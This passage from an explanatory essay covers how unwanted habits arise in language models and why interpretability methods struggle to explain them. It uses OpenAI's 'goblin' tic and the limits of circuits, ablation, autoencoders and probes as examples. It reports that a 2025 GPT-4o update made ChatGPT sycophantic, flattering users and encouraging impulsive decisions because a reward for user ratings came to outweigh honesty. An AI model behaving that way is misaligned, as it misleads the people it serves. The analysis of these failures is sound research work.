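The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. This is consistent with mentions being concentrated in Nerdy responses. For example, if mentions per 10,000 responses rose from 78 to 312 with the Nerdy prompt and from 1 to 4 without it, both rates would have quadrupled and the Nerdy rate would still be 78 times as high.

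A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 1.39 to a rare word's score makes the word about four times as likely, whether its probability started at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Training could therefore produce such a pattern by raising the score of "goblin" equally under every prompt, which would multiply the word's rates by about the same factor. OpenAI does not report whether this happened.

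The habit could also spread through fine-tuning, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as training examples. If rewarded answers contain goblins, a model that imitates them will write more goblins, and some of its answers may become examples too. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Anyone with the data could find this habit by searching for words, unlike the preference for owls that passed through filtered lists of numbers.

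### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Wired reported the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day, along with a command for removing the instruction.

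The fixes did not end the habit at once. In early May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) described a long conversation about a presentation, during which ChatGPT mentioned a "filesystem goblin" and a "spreadsheet goblin".

### Correlation and timing

It is plausible that the reward caused the habit, but the evidence is only correlation and timing. The reward favoured creature words, and those words became more common while it was in use. Some other change to training could have raised mentions of creatures under both prompts. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

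It is also unclear whether the words affected the reward score. Playful answers probably mention goblins more often, so a reward for playfulness would give answers with goblins higher scores on average even if the word itself made no difference. The investigators could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again, much as researchers swapped the text markers between X-rays. OpenAI's account describes no such test.

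The timing is uncertain too. OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and the language blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found goblins and gremlins in old chats going back to GPT-4o. Ace Linguist guesses that they came from the blogging site Tumblr, whose users have long called themselves goblins, and mentions a reported deal in 2024 to train OpenAI's models on Tumblr text. The chats are from only one person, but if they are typical, the reward strengthened a habit that the models already had.

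Learn AI Repeat's *ChatGPT Goblins*, a newsletter article, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 goblin mentions rose by 3,881 per cent in the Nerdy personality and by 64 per cent in the default one, and fell in the "Efficient" and "Professional" ones. If these second-hand figures are right, much less of the habit reached ordinary users than the parallel rise in the training samples would suggest.

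Outsiders can confirm the habit but can't check its cause. Before OpenAI explained the habit, the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* cited evidence of it from traffic on LM Arena, where people compare models. The post also tested prompts meant to elicit goblins, with ten samples per prompt from each model. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once in ten answers, and the three later models never did. The post took the results as evidence against reward training as the cause, but the samples were too small to show this. If 1 per cent of a model's answers mention goblins, a sample of ten will contain no mentions about 90 per cent of the time.

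### An experiment that would settle it

OpenAI could train several copies of a model from the same starting point, switching the Nerdy reward and the reuse of outputs on and off separately. The table shows how often each copy should mention goblins without the Nerdy prompt under each explanation.

| Nerdy reward | Outputs reused | Reward spreads directly | Reward spreads only through reuse | Cause lies elsewhere |
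|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Often | Often | Often |
| On | Off | Often | Rarely | Often |
| Off | On | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Off | Off | Rarely | Rarely | Often |

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, ran a small experiment of this kind on a habit he had planted. He rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then retrained it without the outputs that had earned this reward. In three runs, the habit became 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of random outputs made no difference. The model had already learned the association from ten worked examples, so here too the reward strengthened an existing habit. The work is a single-author preprint, and Nautiyal did these runs before he had checks that each run started afresh and finished.

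Researchers have also run such a test on a behaviour that arose by accident in full-scale training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced an unwanted kind of compliance in OLMo 2 to its preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. Removing the responsible pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent, and swapping which answer was marked as better cut it by 78 per cent. The test was possible because OLMo's developers, unlike OpenAI, publish their data and intermediate models.

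The closest independent study of the goblins suggests that a habit does not automatically spread from one personality to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using one system prompt at a time. One was the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. After training with that sentence, the model's goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with it than with other prompts, so the habit remained mostly tied to the prompt used in training.

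The result changed when the model already had the habit. The table shows average goblin rates in an experiment with three training prompts, with and without earlier goblin training that used no system prompt.

| Training | With the training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

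This makes it more important to know when ChatGPT first mentioned goblins. If it already mentioned them by default, or had learned to from reused outputs, further training under the Nerdy prompt could more easily have raised the rate under other prompts too. But Zhao and colleagues trained their models to mention goblins using examples rather than a reward, and the models had only 4 and 8 billion weights.

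The researchers also used activation patching on their models. Where the habit had not spread beyond its training prompt, restoring the original model's activations at the prompt's own tokens made goblins much rarer. In a model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", where the habit had spread to other prompts, the tokens that introduce every answer mattered more. These results may indicate where a mechanism lies, but nobody has tested this in ChatGPT.

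### The flattery update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had traced another unwanted habit to its training rewards, with less evidence. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update. Its first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

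OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

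A small shift in weighting can do this. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.71 to 0.69. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

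The update did well in OpenAI's tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy specifically. The small group of users who tried the update also liked it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

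The flattery appeared with the update and went away when OpenAI restored the earlier version. This is fairly good evidence that something in the update caused it, but does not show which change was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI reports no versions trained with one change left out, and no measurements like the 76.2 per cent in the goblin case. Testing every combination of three changes would take only eight versions.

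### Repairs without a mechanism

OpenAI dealt with both habits without explaining what happened in the hidden layers. It could restore an older model, retire a personality, add an instruction, drop a reward or filter the data. An instruction works quickly but leaves the weights unchanged, so the habit can return if the instruction is deleted. Removing the reward and the examples should prevent a new model from learning the habit, if OpenAI is right about the cause. Its account gives no figures for how often a model trained after those changes mentioned goblins.

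Developers can also try to stop a habit from spreading. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no system prompt. When they trained Qwen3-4B under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56 to 61 per cent. Developers can use this method without knowing which units produce the goblins.

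None of this explains why a reward for playfulness became a preference for goblins, or what GPT-5.5 had learned that made it mention them without the Nerdy prompt. The search was also unusually easy because the habit involved a specific word, which a habit like flattery does not. Nautiyal tested several methods that use gradients to find the outputs responsible for a habit, and much of their apparent success was unrelated to the habit. In two of three runs, ranking the training steps by gradient size alone did at least as well as the best of these methods. The method that traced OLMo's behaviour to its data needed no search word, but it relied on the model's hidden activations.

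## Why hidden layers obstruct the search for a cause

OpenAI's explanation of the goblins came from training records, which outsiders do not have. Anyone with a network's weights can examine the network itself instead, but superposition and the number of paths through the layers make its computation hard to follow. The methods for finding mechanisms also have weaknesses, several of which are most severe when the behaviour is unintended.

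### Circuits that match a model's successes but not its errors

Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and comparing the circuit's answers with the full model's. If the model is nearly always right, a circuit can pass this test without accounting for any of the model's mistakes.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using a task with a well-known circuit. GPT-2 small receives an unfinished sentence such as "Sara and Courtney went to the park, and Courtney gave a bone to" and must choose between the two names. The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Sara. An earlier study had manually identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task. Some of these heads copy a name into the answer, and others steer the copying heads away from the repeated name.

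The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time, even though it reproduced none of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the sentences that the model got right and those it got wrong. To match an error, a circuit had to give the same wrong answer. The table shows the results when the outputs of the parts outside each circuit were replaced with average outputs.

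| Circuit | Model's correct answers matched | Model's errors matched |
|---|---|---|
| Identified by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Automatic search (ACDC) | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Automatic search (EAP-IG) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Automatic search (Edge Pruning) | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, random guessing would match half of GPT-2's errors, but all four circuits matched fewer than that. The circuits show a way to do the task, but they leave out much of what makes GPT-2 fail at it.

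To find out what the hand-made circuit lacked, the researchers searched 3,574 possible additions and added 63. Each addition was a single attention head at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of errors the circuit matched rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Comparable random additions matched at most 41.3 per cent of the errors, and simply biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name matched 20.4 per cent.

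Some of the missing computation concerned the object in the sentence. The researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word, for example by using "snack" instead of "bone". The enlarged circuit then switched to the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. In 68 of those 107, the correction disappeared if the heads that suppress the repeated name kept their earlier outputs. The object therefore influences which name the model suppresses, even though it is irrelevant to the right answer.

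Circuits may match fewer of a model's errors than its correct answers because the errors are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. On science questions, one circuit for Llama 3.1 matched 80.0 per cent of all correct answers, 54.9 per cent of errors and 46.7 per cent of the close correct answers, so closeness can account for the gap in that case. On the name task, the gap remained for every circuit.

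Circuits do not always match errors poorly. In a task about documenting computer code, one circuit matched 69.4 per cent of the errors and 65.6 per cent of the correct answers. Giving errors more weight in the search also helps. When Zhang and colleagues gave them half of the total weight in one search on the name task, agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

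Another remedy is to allow for more than one mechanism within a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups examples that the model seems to process in similar ways and finds a circuit for each group. It reports that circuits from different variants of a task can share few connections, and that a circuit from one variant can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on examples from another. A single circuit for the whole task can hide these differences, even if it matches the model well on average.

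### Many explanations of one network

A circuit that passes every test may be only one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 computed exclusive-or perfectly.

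They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, which also turned out to be ambiguous. Suppose a hidden unit has these activations:

| First input | Second input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.1 |
| On | Off | 0.4 |
| Off | On | 0.9 |
| On | On | 1.5 |

To read the unit as a logic gate, an investigator has to choose a cut-off above which it counts as on. A cut-off of 0.2 makes it an OR gate, 0.6 makes it a copy of the second input, and 1.2 makes it an AND gate. The rest of the circuit rules out some interpretations, but an average of 536 consistent interpretations remained for each of the 85 circuits, or about 45,500 in total.

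Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network also failed to produce a single explanation. Exclusive-or can be computed, for example, as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms, changed their intermediate values, made the corresponding changes in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and their steps could be assigned to its units in 159 ways.

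When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations that could explain a network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

Larger networks have the same problem, partly because they contain so many possible circuits. For example, 20 connections form about a million subsets. If each connection adds between 0 and 1 to an output, the subsets' totals all lie between 0 and 20. Neighbouring totals are about 0.00002 apart on average, so very different subsets can produce nearly the same output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a more general version of this argument, based on superposition, to prove that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well. The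 proof doesn't show how often a search would find such circuits.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative explanations of the same behaviour in language models from three families by testing every subset of the neurons that a typical analysis would report. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If errors tend to be low-confidence answers, then errors, which investigators most want to explain, may be the least likely to have a unique explanation.

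The multiple circuits could still be different descriptions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that searches using different inputs produced structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Méloux and colleagues also point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it.

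That standard is reasonable for repairing a known fault, provided the competing explanations lead to repairs that work. It is less reassuring for new inputs, because explanations that give the same predictions on every tested case may give different ones elsewhere.

Choosing a different level of detail does not remove the ambiguity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components, such as whole feed-forward blocks, with circuits made of single neurons. The large components recurred across examples of a task, but different tasks used mostly the same ones. The single-neuron circuits were more specific to a task, but they varied too much between examples to describe the task in general.

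### Parts that compensate for one another

Ablating an important part of a large language model often changes its output less than researchers expect, because the remaining parts compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the correct completion is "baseball".

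Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much an attention layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured how far the score fell. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers might also depend on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller. In the middle layers, the rest of the model restored about 70 per cent of the loss. If a middle layer added 1 point to the answer's score, replacing its output would lower the score by only about 0.3.

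When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 compensated by raising the answer's score more than it had before. The late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also compensated by lowering it less.

McGrath and colleagues use a small formula to show how completely this can mislead an investigator. Let the output be

y = x + f

where x normally equals the right answer u. The backup f is 0 as long as x equals u, and becomes u otherwise. In the intact network, x supplies the whole answer. If an investigator sets x to 0, f takes over and y is still u, so the ablation suggests that x does nothing.

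Earlier researchers suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they had trained their model without dropout. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour backups, but they did not test this.

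Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single attention heads across ordinary text and several families of models. It varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Some of it, possibly 30 per cent, involved no backup component. The model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size before it computes the scores. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the vector, so the division increases everything that remains:

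change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

S and S′ are the sizes before and after the ablation. Suppose the answer's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The measured drop is less than half of the head's contribution, although no other part of the model behaves differently.

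Layers also counteract one another in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added, and the average similarity between their vectors was about −0.2. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would rarely have a similarity more than 0.03 from zero. Changing how strongly one layer contributed also changed the strength of the next layer's correction, so the correction is a response to the previous layer's contribution.

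Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as layers adding candidate features and the next layers removing the unsuitable ones. If they are right, a feature an investigator finds in one layer may be gone by the next without ever affecting the answer. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so the transformer design does not necessarily produce it.

These effects make ablation experiments less reliable, but still useful. McGrath and colleagues note that the compensation is usually incomplete, so some effect of the ablation can still be detected. Researchers can also measure a part's direct contribution alongside the effect of removing it, and ablate suspected backups at the same time. A large effect from an ablation is still good evidence that a part matters, though a small effect is poor evidence that it does not.

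### Tools that give convincing results by mistake

Some interpretation tools produce plausible results even when the network has learned nothing. A simple check is to run the tool on a network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues tried this on saliency maps in 2018 and found that some methods produced nearly the same maps after the weights were randomised. Such a map may outline a bird in a photograph because the bird has sharp edges, whether or not the network can recognise birds.

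Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), features from autoencoders trained on the activations of randomised language models scored close to those from trained models on a standard measure of interpretability. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

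Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, even though those autoencoders accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can rebuild activations well using the wrong features. In the example of three colours stored in two units, an autoencoder with a single direction for "red and green together" could rebuild every equal mixture of the two exactly without a feature for either colour.

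The researchers also compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values.

| Test | Trained autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a property from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results cast doubt on the tests more than on any particular feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* itself states that some features clearly come from learned computation. Features can also pass a stricter test. For example, steering with the persona features in misaligned models had a much larger effect than steering with random features.

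Probes can find information that a network never uses, but they can also mislead in another way. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe on the hidden activations of Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models, to predict whether an attempt at a mathematics problem would end in the right answer. To find where failed attempts went wrong, they restarted the model from many points in its written reasoning and counted how often it still succeeded. In some attempts, the model could have succeeded until one particular step, after which it almost never did, while others remained recoverable to the end.

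In the model with 8 billion weights, the probe wrongly rated 81 per cent of the attempts ruined by a single step as likely to be correct, compared with 47 per cent of the recoverable ones. When the researchers trained a second probe differently on the same activations, the order reversed. The first probe scored a ruined attempt above a recoverable one 76 per cent of the time, and the second did so 40 per cent of the time. The first probe's results are therefore not enough to show that the model represents ruined attempts as more likely to be correct, because the order also depends on how researchers train the probe.

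Much of the first probe's success could be matched without access to the hidden layers. Its AUC for predicting wrong answers was 0.81, while a classifier that used only features of the written text, such as the number of sentences, reached 0.77. No single probe was better than a rule based on the length of the reasoning at locating the step that ruined the answer.

Even ablation results depend on what investigators put in place of the missing part. The hand-made circuit for the name task matched 15.2 per cent of GPT-2's errors when Zhang and colleagues used average outputs as replacements, and 40.6 per cent when they used outputs from similar sentences. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a case in which setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

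The best safeguard is to compare each result with a suitable control, such as a randomised network, a random direction or a classifier without access to the hidden layers. Controls rule out many wrong interpretations, although they do not prove that a remaining one is right.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Even a complete account of a network's mechanism would not explain why training produced that mechanism. In the alarm network, whose training data lacked the case where both sensors fire, the weight v from h2 to the output kept its random starting value. The output in that case is 2 + v, and the alarm sounds if this is above 0.5, so it sounds only if v is above −1.5. If the builders draw v from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 7 per cent of their networks will stay silent when both sensors fire. All these networks have zero loss, and the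 builders cannot tell the silent ones from the rest with any test that leaves out the missing case.

D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in 2020 and called it underspecification. Networks with equal test scores can behave differently in other conditions, because the training data and the loss do not determine which of many equally good solutions a network reaches. An investigator who examines why an alarm stayed silent can find the negative weight, but nothing in the finished network shows that the weight resulted by chance from the random starting values.

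Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most research on internal mechanisms describes what a finished model computes, often in a single version of a single model, without explaining why the model developed that computation. They cite studies in which findings changed with the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and other chance elements of training. Sparse autoencoders can also learn different features when they start from different random weights, even if they are trained to describe the same model.

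Tracing a behaviour to the training data does not always give a single answer. Examples that come late in training tend to influence a model more, so the examples responsible for a behaviour in one training run may differ from those that would produce it whatever their order. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse the two.

Researchers can address underspecification by training several networks that differ only in their random seeds and looking for behaviour that varies between them, though this is expensive for the largest models. They can also save copies of a model during training to see when a mechanism appears, as Patrawala and colleagues did with OLMo 7B. The opposition between neighbouring layers was absent after 5 per cent of training, had begun to appear by 21 per cent, and then strengthened. This shows that the model learned the pattern during its main training,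 but not why the pattern was useful.

Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training produces it, intervene if training is going wrong, and eventually design training to give models the properties they want. Researchers can already predict a large model's loss fairly well from its size and the computing power used to train it, but predicting its biases or unsafe behaviour is much harder.

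### Complete or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they can hope to explain. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely, from a pragmatic one, which aims for safety interventions on particular tasks. They think it is still unclear whether current methods are adequate for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

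The case for complete understanding starts with the fact that researchers have full access to a network's internals and have already explained some very small networks completely, such as the symmetry detector. Méloux and colleagues also note that networks often work nearly as well after researchers remove many of their connections, which supports the assumption that a small part of a network carries out each task. If so, large models may be hard to explain because current methods are immature, not because there is a permanent limit.

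Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, share some of this optimism. They argue that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, because the network's design, its data and the rule that updates its weights are all open to inspection. As evidence that a theory is emerging, they cite both simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly and simple laws that hold across many models. But they expect this theory to describe broad properties of training, much as physicists describe the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They compare a complete description to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use, so their optimism does not extend to explaining every behaviour of every network.

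Supporters of partial explanations can point to GPT-2, where a circuit with 63 additions still failed to match a quarter of the errors, even though the name task has only two possible answers and the model is tiny by current standards. Méloux and colleagues mention mathematical results showing that some questions about a network's internals are inherently hard to compute, which could put complete explanations of large models out of reach. A partial explanation can still be useful. The researchers who traced the repeated-word failure to one or two neurons could repair it without understanding the rest of the model.

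The disagreement would narrow if researchers measured how much of a model they must include to reproduce both its successes and its errors. If a small circuit matched nearly all of GPT-2's errors on the name task, complete explanations of larger models would look more plausible. A circuit that had to include most of the model to match those errors would not make the model simpler to explain.

Researchers have to choose a task before they can look for its circuit, so their explanations, however accurate, leave out any unintended behaviour that nobody has thought to examine.
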